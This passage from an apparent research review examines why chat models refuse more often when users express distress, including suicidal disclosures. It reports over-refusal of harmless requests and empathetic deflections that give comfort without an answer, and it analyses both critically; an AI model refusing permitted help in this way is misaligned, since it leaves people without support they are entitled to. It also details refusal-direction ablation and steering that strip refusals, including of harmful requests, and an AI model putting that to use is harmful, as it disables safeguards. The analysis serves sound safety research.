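| User who prefers coffee to tea | 45% | 40% |

Making the user seem less selfish raised the response rate by 14 percentage points, compared with 3 for steering against refusal. Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that changing the perceived user works better than changing refusal directly.

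That comparison depends on a weak refusal vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting a refusal direction that Sun and colleagues computed with Arditi and colleagues' method cut refusals of harmful requests from 86.5% to 2%. Adding the vector for an irrelevant trait, being a coffee drinker, raised the response rate by 6 points, twice as much as steering against refusal did. The largest effect is likely to be somewhat exaggerated, because the experiment tested 26 combinations of vector and sign on only 100 requests.

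The vector for selfishness may not have isolated selfishness either. Its cosine similarity with the refusal vector was 0.88. Both came from questions with yes-or-no answers, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that vectors associated with "yes" resembled one another regardless of subject. This could explain why subtracting selfishness had a large effect but adding altruism had almost none.

To see how steering changed the model's interpretation of requests, they also copied steered activations into a new prompt that asked about the user's motives. After they subtracted selfishness, the model was more likely to describe the motives as good. For example, it explained a request about making a loud noise with household items as a fun way to relieve stress. Steering made little difference on the small share of requests that had become inoffensive when rewritten. Both findings fit the explanation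 that steering affects refusal by changing how harmful a request seems to the model.

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) changed the model's own persona instead. Steering it toward a "compliant" character also sharply reduced refusals, although many of the replies were incoherent or irrelevant. So a vector's effect on refusals isn't enough to show that it represents the user.

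### Reading and rewriting beliefs about the user

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more careful way to isolate what a model believes about its user. One copy of the model read a conversation and a second copy did not. The researchers trained a small network to compress an activation from the first copy into 128 numbers and add them to the second copy's activations, until the second copy answered multiple-choice questions about the user much as a model that had read the conversation did. The 128 numbers therefore had to carry the information needed to answer those questions.

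The researchers then changed the user's perceived intent in Llama 3.1 8B from adversarial to benign while the model responded to harmful requests. The refusal rate fell from 98% to 62%. Changing the perceived gender or steering in random directions lowered it to 87%. So 11 points of the 36-point drop could come from almost any intervention of that strength, and the other 25 or so seem specific to intent.

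"Intent" might still be too narrow a name for what changed. More than half of the training conversations were adversarial prompts, so the direction could represent harmful requests as well as malicious users. The direction was also closely aligned with those for hostility, distrust of AI and intolerance of errors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 among the four. If the model represents distressed users along this shared axis, distress could affect refusals by making a user seem hostile or untrustworthy, but no published experiment tests this.

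The method covers the user's perceived emotional state, with the options neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad and excited. Some of the questions describe the stressed user as "overwhelmed" or "under pressure". Holmov and colleagues could therefore make the model represent a calm shed owner as stressed without changing the message. They don't report testing whether this changes refusals. Such a test would need to check for side effects, because in Llama, changing one belief altered an average of 37% of the answers about other beliefs, compared with 78% of the answers about the intended one.

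A direction learned from openings that state distress explicitly, such as "I am shaking and I can't calm down," might not detect distress that a user reveals gradually over a long conversation. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on prompts that began with explicit statements, such as "I don't have much money." In Llama, these probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, using a measure that combines precision and recall. They scored only 0.43 on beliefs the model had formed from natural conversations, where chance was 0.34.

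## A paired test of distressed and calm requests

Steering along an emotion direction shows how an imposed state can affect refusals, but not how a distressed user's own words affect them. Miao and colleagues compared refusals under distressed and calm openings, then tried to undo the effect of the distress inside the model with a method called EmoRSS (emotion-guided refusal subspace steering). Their October 2026 study seems to be the closest published experiment to the shed owner's case.

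### The requests and the openings

The researchers took 512 requests, half of them harmful, from four existing test sets. They built the method on half of these requests and tested it on the other half, so each model's results come from 128 harmless and 128 harmful requests.

The harmless requests aren't typical of what people ask chatbots. Half of them came from *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024). Models rarely refuse randomly chosen everyday prompts, so Cui and colleagues had a model rewrite harmful prompts into safe ones that still look suspicious, then kept those that a majority of three other models judged safe. They estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that pass this check are harmful anyway, which would be about one of the 64 in the test.

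Another quarter came from a set of handwritten questions such as the best way to gut a fish. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) attribute refusals of these questions to models' oversensitivity to particular words. Models could be oversensitive to "overwhelmed" as easily as to "gut". The padlock question would fit in either set, since it is innocent but a burglar could also ask it.

There were 48 pairs of openings, eight in each of six styles. Some state the feeling outright, while others describe bodily sensations or overloaded thoughts. The remaining styles restrain the distress behind controlled sentences, let it build up, or express it in clipped ones. One of the clipped pairs is:

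- Calm: "I feel composed. My body feels settled."
- Distressed: "I feel overwhelmed. My body feels tense."

One human and GPT-4o independently rated a sample of 64 complete pairs, each with an opening and a request. They rated the distressed versions 2.73 points higher for distress on a five-point scale. They found no pair in which the opening changed what the user wanted or whether the request was harmful. The median naturalness score was 4 out of 5 in both conditions, the minimum the researchers had set beforehand.

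With 48 pairs, the results depend less on any one text than those of FreakOut-LLM, which used five stressful narratives. But each pair appears with fewer than three harmless test requests on average, which is too few to compare the six styles. The published examples express distress with obvious words, such as "anxiety", "distress" and "overwhelmed", even in the restrained style. None conveys it through circumstances alone, as in "The bailiffs come at nine and I haven't slept since Sunday", so a model that reacted only to emotional vocabulary could react to all of them.

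The test compares distressed requests with requests that declare calm, rather than with the bare request, and declaring calm is also unusual. In one example, the user says they feel "level" and asks Qwen3 8B for a story about a character who uses heroin. Qwen wrote a story in which "level" seems to be a name for the drug. Some of the difference between the two conditions may therefore come from calm wording making refusal less likely.

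### More refusals of harmless requests

Llama 3.1 8B refused 17.19% of the harmless requests with calm openings and 21.35% with distressed ones. Qwen's rate rose much further, from 6.25% to 22.91%. Miao and colleagues call this emotion-induced over-refusal.

The same tendency was present before the models wrote anything. Distressed openings moved the activations toward refusal. They also raised the first-token score, which compares refusing and complying first words in the response, by an average of 0.73 in Llama and 3.23 in Qwen. This score is more sensitive than a count of refusals because it can change even when the model's decision stays the same.

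Compliance with harmful requests did not shift consistently between calm and distressed openings. Qwen's harmful compliance rate was 1.56% with calm openings and 0.52% with distressed ones, a difference of one or two replies. Llama fulfilled none of the 128 harmful requests from distressed users. Rates this low can hardly fall, so the test couldn't have detected much additional caution. It could have detected a large increase in harmful compliance, but none occurred.

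The test might have missed a small increase. When there are zero harmful replies, the usual confidence interval has zero width, as though the rate were known exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval for small tests. For zero harmful replies out of 128, the Wilson interval runs from zero to 2.9%, which does not rule out an increase of one percentage point like the one in FreakOut-LLM.

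In one of the two published examples of refusals, Qwen declined to write the heroin story when the user reported powerful anxiety instead of feeling level. It said that writing about illegal drugs could be harmful, then recommended professional help for anxiety. In the other, Llama refused the request about a story that resembles a deception without giving a reason, and only suggested help. Qwen's reply looks as if distress made the request seem more harmful, while Llama's looks more like a direct effect of distress on refusal. However, the reason a model gives may have little to do with what caused the refusal.

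### From a probe to a correction

The method has five steps:

1. **Find a layer where refusal is easy to detect.** The researchers trained a probe at each layer to separate calm requests that the model refused from those it answered. They read the activations at the last position before the reply and selected layer 22 in Llama and layer 25 in Qwen. Given one refused and one answered request, the probes would rank the refused one higher 99.8% and 99.0% of the time.
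2. **Turn the probe into a direction.** Each number in the activation had been divided by its standard deviation s before training. Dividing each probe weight θ by the same s gives a direction in the original units, (θ₁/s₁, θ₂/s₂, …), which the researchers scaled to length 1. Call it w.
3. **Select features.** Of the 16,384 features in a sparse autoencoder, they kept the 32 whose directions φ were most closely aligned with w.
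4. **Measure the effect of distress.** For each of the 32 features, they calculated δ, the average difference in its strength between distressed and calm versions of the same requests. Together these give a vector, v = δ₁φ₁ + δ₂φ₂ + … + δ₃₂φ₃₂.
5. **Subtract it.** While the model processed a new distressed request, they changed the activation at the same layer and position to h′ = h − ρv, then let the model reply normally. At natural strength, ρ is 1.

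The shed example shows what this changes. Suppose there are only two refusal features, φ₁ = (0, 0, 1) and φ₂ = (0.6, 0, 0.8), and that distressed openings raise their strengths by 1 and 0.5 on average. The distressed message again produces h = (2, 1, 3), and the distress direction is d = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Then:

- v = 1 × (0, 0, 1) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (0.3, 0, 1.4)
- h′ = (2, 1, 3) − (0.3, 0, 1.4) = (1.7, 1, 1.6)
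- h·d = 2 and h′·d = 1.7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.82

The third number, which accounts for most of the refusal signal here, falls by almost half. The value along the distress direction d falls by only 9%, so a distress probe would still classify the message as distressed. If d were at right angles to all the selected features, the subtraction would not change the value along d.

The probes' near-perfect scores may overstate how well they detect refusal. Half of the requests were harmful, and if the models refused nearly all of those, as they did in the test, a probe could score well by detecting harm instead. Using activations from the end of the prompt reduces this risk, because Zhao and colleagues found that activations there reflect refusal more than harmfulness, but the probes could still be detecting a mixture of the two.

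Some evidence supports choosing features by their alignment with a probe. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found that the features most similar to a probe direction were usually among those that standard selection methods ranked highest for steering. But alignment doesn't guarantee that a feature influences the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) report in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that in Gemma 2 models, features that detect a pattern in the input rarely also promote related words in the output. Steering worked two to three times better after they excluded features with little effect on the output.

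Miao and colleagues selected their 32 features by alignment alone, so some may accompany refusals without contributing to them. But the layers they used are a little over two-thirds of the way through each model, about where Arad and colleagues found that features with a strong effect on output become common.

### Subtracting the shift at natural strength

The test at ρ = 1 measures how many of the additional refusals disappear when the researchers remove the average shift in the 32 features. It resembles the version of the swap that keeps the distressed wording and restores an internal value, but every request gets the same correction, which will be too large for some and too small for others. As a control, the researchers subtracted a random vector of the same length as v.

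The published rates give these shares:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in benign refusal with distress | 21.35 − 17.19 = 4.16 points | 22.91 − 6.25 = 16.66 points |
| Reduction from subtracting v | 2.60 points | 4.94 points |
| Share of the rise | 2.60 ÷ 4.16 = 63% | 4.94 ÷ 16.66 = 30% |
| Reduction from a random direction | 1.82 points | 1.82 points |
| Share of the rise | 1.82 ÷ 4.16 = 44% | 1.82 ÷ 16.66 = 11% |

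On these figures, most of the apparent benefit in Llama comes from altering the activation, regardless of direction. The difference between the effects of v and the random direction is 19% of the rise in both models.

The 1.82-point difference is almost certainly an artefact of averaging, since a random direction would be unlikely to have exactly the same effect in two different models. Without intervention, Llama refused 9 of 64, 11 of 32 and 5 of 32 distressed requests from the three sources of harmless prompts. The published 21.35% is the average of those three percentages, which gives each source equal weight. Counted together, they are 25 refusals out of 128, or 19.53%, exactly the published rate with the random direction. For Qwen, the total is 27 out of 128, or 21.09%, which also exactly matches its published rate with the random direction.

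Qwen's harmful compliance rates fit this explanation too. The published rate is 0.52% without intervention and 0.78% with the random direction, but both correspond to a single harmful reply. Counting replies gives a simpler picture:

| Harmless requests refused, out of 128 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 22 | 8 |
| Distressed | 25 | 27 |
| Distressed, random direction subtracted | 25 | 27 |
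| Distressed, v subtracted | 24 | 23 |

The random direction made no net difference. Subtracting v removed one of three additional refusals in Llama (33%) and four of 19 in Qwen (21%). The calm counts are less certain than the others, because 17.19% and 6.25% could result from either way of averaging. If they are averages across the three sources, Qwen refused between 6 and 12 calm requests, still far fewer than 27. Llama's calm count could be from 17 to 33.

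Qwen's rise is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Even if none of the 8 requests it refused when calm were among the 27 it refused when distressed, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 500 experiments. The Llama result is much weaker. Its three changed decisions all went in the same direction, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time. The four refusals that the subtraction removed in Qwen are also weak evidence, since four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

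The first-token score provides better evidence that the subtraction has a specific effect. In Qwen, the subtraction reduced the shift from 3.23 to 2.09, or 35%, while the random direction increased it slightly to 3.40. In Llama, the shift fell from 0.73 to 0.61, or 16%. A single random direction is a weak control, and testing many would show how much the score varies when the direction is irrelevant.

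A second control moved the activation only along the refusal direction w, and as far along w as the main correction did. For Qwen's complete replies at natural strength, this left 24 refusals, only one more than EmoRSS, although Miao and colleagues conclude that correcting the 32 features restores answers more effectively than using one direction.

The first-token scores differ far more. Moving along w reduced the shift only from 3.23 to 3.18. Since both corrections moved the activation equally far along w, most of the effect of v on the score probably comes from parts of the 32 features that point in other directions. Those parts could be further dimensions of refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found that mistaken refusals in Llama 3.1 8B vary along more dimensions than justified ones, so ablating a single refusal direction corrects them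 only partly. Alternatively, the features may also represent something connected with distress, such as a tendency to recommend professional help.

Even a perfect subtraction of v would leave much of the shift along w, because the 32 features account for 30.2% of the average shift in Llama and 59.0% in Qwen. The small reductions in refusals therefore don't mean that the rest of the effect bypasses the model's representation of refusal.

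### Ten and twenty times the natural shift

The study's headline result uses much stronger steering, with ρ = 20 in Llama and ρ = 10 in Qwen. The researchers chose these values on the half of the data they had used to build the method. Benign refusal on distressed requests fell to 7.29% in both models:

| Method | Llama, benign refusal | Llama, harmful compliance | Qwen, benign refusal | Qwen, harmful compliance |
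|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 21.35% | 0.00% | 22.91% | 0.52% |
| Prompt against needless refusals | 15.10% | 2.60% | 41.15% | 0.52% |
| Ablating one refusal direction | 26.05% | 3.65% | 11.46% | 2.08% |
| AdaCD, which adjusts refusal words | 8.33% | 4.69% | 10.94% | 1.04% |
| EmoRSS, amplified | 7.29% | 0.00% | 7.29% | 2.08% |

EmoRSS had the lowest benign refusal rate of the methods that kept harmful compliance below 5% in both models, but one competing method, ablating a single refusal direction, may have been at a disadvantage. It left Llama refusing more harmless requests than before and fulfilling few harmful ones. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, steering against a direction calculated the same way almost eliminated the same model's refusals of harmful requests. They used a different intervention and different test requests, but the contrast suggests that the ablation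 in this comparison was unusually weak.

Amplified EmoRSS looks promising as a practical way to reduce needless refusals, but it is a misleading measure of what distress does. In Llama, it lowered benign refusal by 14.06 points, more than three times the 4.16 points that distress had added, and took the rate far below the 17.19% for calm users. It must therefore have removed refusals that had nothing to do with distress. In Qwen, the reduction was 94% of the rise, but Miao and colleagues caution that such a figure isn't the share of the effect that the features mediate. A different ρ would have given a different percentage.

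With the stronger steering, Qwen also fulfilled four harmful requests instead of one, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 65.0% to 61.5%. Llama's score rose slightly, from 58.4% to 60.3%.

At this strength, the correction had to be restricted to the selected features. When the researchers subtracted the shift without that restriction, Llama refused only 1.56% of harmless requests, but its MMLU score fell to 24.1%, about the same as guessing among four options. A very low refusal rate can therefore be a sign that steering has damaged the model.

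They also applied the correction at other layers. At an adjacent layer, it worked nearly as well in Llama, which refused 7.81% of benign requests, and less well in Qwen, which refused 13.02%. At the final layer, Llama refused 16.15% and Qwen refused 24.48%, so the correction didn't help in Qwen.

Sun and colleagues propose that emotion affects refusal by changing the odds of words such as "can't". Changing the final layer only at the last position before the reply can directly affect only the choice of the first token. The same change in an earlier layer also alters what later layers store and use for the rest of the reply. The weak result at the final layer suggests that the correction does more than discourage a refusing first word. But a correction calculated for layer 22 may have a different meaning at the final layer, so the evidence is only suggestive.

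### Comfort without an answer

To count empathetic deflections, which offer comfort but no answer, Miao and colleagues adapted a scheme from *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The scheme classifies a reply by whether it carries out the task, even if it contains a statement to the contrary, and separately records whether the reply expresses concern for the user's feelings or situation.

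Before any correction, Llama gave no substantive answer to 30 of the 128 distressed users. It refused 25 requests, so at least five of the unanswered ones were not counted as refusals. With amplified steering, 16 went unanswered and 10 were refused, which leaves at least six unanswered requests that were not counted as refusals. The steering clearly reduced refusals, but these totals don't indicate that it also reduced deflections.

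Qwen refused 27 requests by one measure, but by the other only 18 of its replies lacked a substantive answer, so at least nine replies were classed as both refusals and answers. In some of these, Qwen may have declined at first and then helped anyway, which Röttger and colleagues call partial refusal. The rise in Qwen's refusal rate may therefore exaggerate how much help distressed users lost. The researchers sorted only the replies to distressed requests in this way, so there is no equivalent figure for calm users.

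Amplified steering raised the number of substantive answers from 98 to 112 in Llama, a gain of 10.94 percentage points (95% CI 5.47 to 17.19), and from 110 to 119 in Qwen, a gain of 7.03 points (95% CI 3.12 to 11.72). Only one previously answered request no longer received an answer.

Llama acknowledged the user's emotion in 30 of its 98 original answers, and Qwen did so in 61 of its 110. Qwen often responded to the distress and still did what the user asked, so distress can affect a model's tone without causing a refusal. With amplified steering, 9 of these 30 Llama answers and 18 of the 61 Qwen answers became direct ones. The shed owner, for example, might still get the advice about bolt cutters but without the kind first sentence. Either the selected features influence sympathy as well as refusal, or steering at this strength affects more than its target.

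### The untested link

Miao and colleagues did not train a probe for distress, find a distress direction, or change the model's representation of how the user feels, so their results can't show whether the model responds to the user's distress or has learned an association with words like "overwhelmed".

Different openings would help to separate the effect of emotional words from that of the user's own distress. The opening "My neighbour feels overwhelmed. Her body feels tense" keeps the emotional words but assigns the distress to someone else. If refusals rose just as much, the user's own distress would be an unlikely explanation. The message about the bailiffs implies that the user is distressed without naming the emotion.

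The study also compared distress only with calm, so joyful or angry openings might have increased refusals too. When Sun and colleagues steered the same Llama model toward each of six emotions, all six increased its refusals of harmful requests.

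## Disclosures of suicidal thoughts

Unlike the shed owner, who asks for something specific, someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts often asks for nothing except a reply. There may be no dangerous information to withhold, in which case refusing means declining to talk to the person. Goel and colleagues point out in *Risk and Refusal* that suicide-prevention guidance recommends acknowledging the distress, staying engaged and connecting the person with help. A model may still need to refuse a request for a method of self-harm, but it can respond to the rest of the message.

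Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that an abrupt refusal can do harm, because a user in severe distress may have felt supported until a scripted disclaimer ended the conversation. They did not test this argument. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes a study in which only 4% of chatbot replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention content, which may reflect excessive caution.

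### How often models refuse to engage

Goel and colleagues had eight models reply to 1,504 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 posts from a dataset for detecting self-harm, and 243 posts from X that annotators had labelled as self-harm.

The harmful compliance rate is of little use here because most of the posts request nothing harmful. Instead, the researchers had GPT-5-nano judge each reply in two ways. It first decided whether the model had refused to engage. Refusals included explicit statements such as "I can't help with that", as well as replies that only referred the person elsewhere or offered only generic sympathy. A reply that addressed the person's situation and also gave a crisis line did not count as a refusal. GPT-5-nano then checked each reply for 29 faults, such as missing signs of suicide risk, giving inaccurate information or affirming a harmful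 belief. Replies with at least one fault counted as risky.

Given a simple instruction to be helpful and empathetic, Phi-4-mini refused to engage with 20.9 to 28.4% of posts, depending on the dataset. Llama 3.1 8B refused 9.5 to 18.9%, GPT-4o mini refused 3.3 to 7.0%, and the other five models refused at most 2.9%. MedGemma, a small medical model from Google, refused only 0.7% of the Reddit posts, but 63.9% of its replies were risky.

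The researchers also varied the prompt in a two-by-two design. They either did or did not tell the model what a classifier or human annotators had detected in the post, such as loneliness or self-harm. Separately, they either did or did not include a protocol that they had developed with clinicians. For a person in crisis, the protocol asks for a short reply that expresses concern, acknowledges the distress, gives emergency contacts, encourages the person to reach someone they trust and asks whether they are safe. These are the results for the Reddit posts in the two models that refused most:

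| Added to the prompt | Phi-4-mini, refused | Phi-4-mini, risky | Llama 3.1 8B, refused | Llama 3.1 8B, risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.5% | 49.3% | 12.9% | 55.5% |
| Labels | 18.6% | 59.4% | 1.2% | 71.8% |
| Guidance | 10.7% | 5.2% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| Labels and guidance | 0.7% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 2.7% |

The labels nearly eliminated refusals in Llama, which may suggest that recognizing suicidal distress is not enough to make a model refuse. But the prompt with labels also told the model to use them to guide its empathy and to aim for a compassionate reply, so this instruction may have had more effect than the information in the labels.

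Guidance reduced both refusals and risky replies. Some of the drop in risky replies follows from how the researchers measured them, since the protocol calls for the same behaviors that score well on the checklist. The protocol also forbids general advice in a crisis, so models have fewer chances to give inaccurate information.

Recent chatbots rarely seem to dismiss a disclosure outright. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each began with a simulated user disclosing suicidal thoughts. All 17 chatbots recommended outside help, 99.7% of the time in the first reply, and they also asked about the user's safety in 72.6% of first replies. The user then declined the help, often asking to keep talking instead. All but three of the chatbots offered to continue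 in at least 82.5% of their replies to this refusal.

The models differed mainly in how long they kept recommending help. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the user first declined, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten times the user declined. Nepal and colleagues did not count refusals to engage, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those for Phi-4-mini. The experiments on what causes such refusals used two small models that refuse unusually often.

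### Removing the refusal direction

To test whether these refusals use the same mechanism as refusals of harmful requests, Goel and colleagues computed a refusal direction from 255 harmful and 255 harmless instructions. They had first removed the five harmful instructions that mentioned suicide or self-harm, and they used none of the posts.

The direction nevertheless predicted which posts the models would refuse. Given one post that Phi-4-mini explicitly refused and one it engaged with, the refused post had the higher value along the direction 73 to 90% of the time, depending on the dataset. For Llama, this was 88 to 93%. The prediction was less accurate when hand-offs and generic sympathy also counted as refusals. By this broader definition, posts that gpt-oss-20b refused had the higher value 83% of the time on the Reddit posts but only 49% of the time on the self-harm detection dataset,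 where chance is 50%. Both figures are uncertain because the model refused only 22 and 20 posts in these datasets, respectively.

The researchers then ablated the direction at every layer and token. For each model, they used all the posts it had refused and, where possible, an equal number it had engaged with, so the refusal rates below are much higher than the rates across all posts. When they generated the replies without ablation a second time, Phi-4-mini refused 35.3% of the Reddit subset instead of the original 50%, so refusal depends partly on chance.

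| Reddit subset | Explicit refusal | Any refusal | Names the suicide risk | Risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, unaltered | 19.7% | 35.3% | 49.8% | 44.7% |
| Phi-4-mini, refusal direction ablated | 0.5% | 18.6% | 38.4% | 71.4% |
| Phi-4-mini, random direction ablated | 17.2% | 31.4% | 51.9% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unaltered | 18.6% | 34.0% | 73.7% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal direction ablated | 0.0% | 0.3% | 52.6% | 71.9% |
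| Llama 3.1 8B, random direction ablated | 15.2% | 30.9% | 74.5% | 46.4% |

Phi-4-mini's explicit refusal rate, which had ranged from 19.7 to 31.3% across the three datasets, fell to at most 0.7%. Since the direction came from instructions unrelated to suicide, this is strong evidence that the model's general refusal mechanism contributes to these refusals. The researchers chose layer 16 partly because the direction there predicted refusals of the posts. That choice doesn't explain the result, because a direction from layer 21, which they selected using only the general instructions, also eliminated explicit refusals.

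The share of less explicit refusals in Phi-4-mini's replies did not fall after ablation. Hand-offs and generic sympathy made up 15.6% of replies before ablation (35.3 − 19.7) and 18.1% afterward. Some explicit refusals may have become hand-offs, which would hide a drop in the original less explicit refusals. Alternatively, these replies may come from a separate supportive or crisis response that doesn't need the refusal direction. In Llama, ablation removed both explicit and less explicit refusals, so its hand-offs seem to depend on the direction.

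Suppressing refusal also made the replies riskier, partly because an answer offers more opportunities for error than a refusal does. But in Phi-4-mini, risky replies rose by 26.7 percentage points while refusals fell by only 16.7, so ablation probably also worsened replies that did not replace refusals. Both models named the suicide risk less often. Ablating a refusal direction in Llama is also known to impair its moral judgments, so the intervention may remove information that the model needs to recognize danger.

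### Subtracting and restoring the effect of guidance

Guidance moved both models' activations away from refusal. If that shift is why they refused less, making the same shift without the guidance should also reduce refusals, and reversing it with the guidance present should bring them back. Goel and colleagues tested both predictions.

Let r be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and let g be the average amount by which guidance lowers the value along it. The two interventions are:

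- without guidance, h′ = h − gr
- with guidance, h′ = h + gr

For the Reddit posts, g was 7.72 in Phi-4-mini and 1.36 in Llama. As a control, the researchers made shifts of the same size in a random direction. The guidance in this test included the labels. The table shows the share of the Reddit subset that each model refused, counting all kinds of refusal:

| | Phi-4-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
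| No guidance | 35.3% | 34.0% |
| No guidance, shift subtracted | 15.2% | 14.9% |
| No guidance, random shift subtracted | 32.8% | 31.7% |
| Guidance | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Guidance, shift added back | 10.5% | 0.5% |
| Guidance, random shift added | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Both predictions held in Phi-4-mini. Guidance lowered its refusals by 33.6 points. Subtracting the shift produced 20.1 points of that reduction (60%), while adding the shift back reversed only 8.8 points (26%). The estimated share depends on which wording the researchers keep, as in the invented padlock example.

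These percentages are not reliable estimates of mediation, though. On the other two datasets, adding the shift back raised refusals above their level without guidance, possibly because the researchers derived the shift from activations at the end of the prompt but applied it at every token, including those of the reply. On one dataset, refusals rose from 18.5 to 47.0%, compared with 37.4% without guidance, which would make the "share" 151%. A random shift, used as a control, lowered refusals under guidance on that dataset from 18.5 to 6.5%. At layer 21, subtracting a random shift on the Reddit posts reduced refusals to 24.0%, close to the 18.7% for the real shift. The evidence that adding the shift back causes refusals is more consistent, because random shifts never increased them by a comparable amount.

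In Llama, explicit refusals fell from 18.6% to 6.2% with the real shift and to 7.7% with a random one. Goel and colleagues conclude that random shifts had effects similar to those of the real one, which is true of explicit refusals but not of all refusals together, as the table shows. Much of the random shift's effect was therefore to replace explicit refusals with softer ones.

Adding the shift back had no effect in Llama, which could mean that guidance also works in some other way or that the shift was too small to overcome it. In a separate sample of 200 Reddit posts, a stronger addition along the same direction raised Llama's refusals under guidance to 23.0%, while an equally strong addition along a random direction produced no refusals.

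Adding the shift back made Phi-4-mini refuse more often, but only 3.7% of its replies were risky, compared with 44.7% without guidance. Most of the improvement from guidance therefore came from something other than the change along the refusal direction.

### Distress or self-harm vocabulary

These experiments show that text from distressed people can engage the mechanism that models use to refuse harmful requests, but not that a representation of distress engages it. The posts also contain words about death and self-harm, which are common in requests that models learn to refuse. Goel and colleagues had no calm versions of the posts and did not compute or alter a distress direction. They acknowledge that their results don't establish whether models interpret the disclosures as harmful requests.

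It is also uncertain whether the model treated the writer of each post as its user, because the instruction in the prompt was to respond to "the following post".

Self-harm vocabulary and personal distress are also hard to separate inside a model. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, trained probes on activations from four small models, using samples from two of the same datasets. Given a self-harm post and a control post, the best probe for each model ranked the self-harm post higher 92 to 97% of the time on one dataset and 70 to 82% on the other. On the harder dataset, the probes' false alarms were mostly mental health advocacy, posts with content warnings, and descriptions of someone else's crisis, which use crisis vocabulary without expressing the writer's own distress. The probes also missed many posts that described self-harm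 figuratively.

A better comparison would use distressed posts without suicidal vocabulary. For *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) assembled 153 posts about loneliness or lack of love that don't mention suicide or death, and 654 that express suicidal thoughts. Suicidal vocabulary can't explain a model's refusal of any of the 153 posts, although the two groups probably also differ in severity and subject. The researchers studied how models respond when a post also includes the writer's identity, such as gay, Muslim or disabled. Including it made relatively little difference to refusals of the suicidal posts.

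In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel and colleagues looked for concepts related to distress in three other small models. They traced which internal features contributed to particular words in 20 replies that paid little attention to the person's risk. In Gemma 2 2B, features that another model had labelled as distress fed into a group of features for hedging and negation, which contributed to phrases such as "I'm not sure". This resembles the proposed chain from distress to refusal. But the researchers selected only poor replies, did not compare refused posts with answered ones, and did not alter the features. They describe the traces as a source of hypotheses, not evidence of cause.

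Rewriting the posts could distinguish between the two explanations. One version could keep the self-harm vocabulary but have a calm volunteer describe a shift on a crisis line. Another could express despair without mentioning death or injury. If only the first raised the value along the refusal direction, vocabulary would be the more likely cause.

### How refusals are worded and received

Responses that count equally toward a refusal rate can differ considerably in wording. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li and colleagues collected replies from 16 models to 200 harmful prompts. Llama 3.1 8B gave no reason in 77% of its refusals, most of which were some version of "I can't fulfill that request." GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. On emotional prompts, it sometimes added a sentence of sympathy before the same stock refusal.

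Newer models usually gave a reason for refusing, most often an ethical one, and apologized less. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 apologized in at most 4%.

Refusals about suicide and self-harm expressed the most empathy and regret of any category in the study, and were the least likely to criticize the request. Even so, about 40% described what the user wanted as wrong or harmful. Li and colleagues worry that this could deepen the shame that people with suicidal thoughts often already feel. They did not test how users react, and the category contained only 15 prompts, which the researchers had selected as harmful requests. A model might well be less judgmental toward someone who discloses suicidal thoughts without making a harmful request.

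Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals about their reactions, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the 32 users had encountered a refusal while seeking support.

Some users described an outright refusal as shaming, or as the loss of a friend. But one user found gentler redirections "distancing" and preferred outright refusals, because at least it was clear what had happened. One of the professionals interviewed thought that a hopeless person would probably conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me."

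The professionals generally supported referring people to human care because they considered a chatbot's replies too unpredictable in a crisis. But one said giving only a crisis number could feel as if the AI were "hanging up". Users' reactions to referrals depended partly on their circumstances. One user, who lived ten minutes from a crisis centre, later decided the chatbot had been right to send him for help. Another avoided crisis lines because she feared losing her privacy or having the police arrive.

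In the survey, participants rated example refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Professionals' ratings averaged 4.07 and users' 3.64, both close to the neutral midpoint, and opinions within each group varied widely. The examples came from news reports and Reddit discussions, which overrepresent bad experiences, and the participants were volunteers in the United States. The study therefore shows several ways a distressed person can experience a refusal as rejection, but not how often refusals cause harm.

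Participants suggested attributing the refusal to the system's limits instead of the user's behaviour. One user had reacted better to a companion app that apologized and said it was still learning to talk about the topic. Others wanted the model to ask what they meant before refusing, or to let them keep talking even if it could no longer respond as usual. One professional proposed asking which of two crisis services the person would be more likely to use, since having a choice can restore some sense of control.

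## What these interventions can and cannot prove

Sun and colleagues changed how often models refuse by steering them along emotion axes. Four conditions must hold for this result to show that distressed users get more refusals because the model represents their distress. The effect must come from the emotion itself rather than from the disturbance to the model. Real messages must produce activations similar to the steered ones. The direction must represent the user's distress rather than something correlated with it. Finally, the refusals must be counted correctly.

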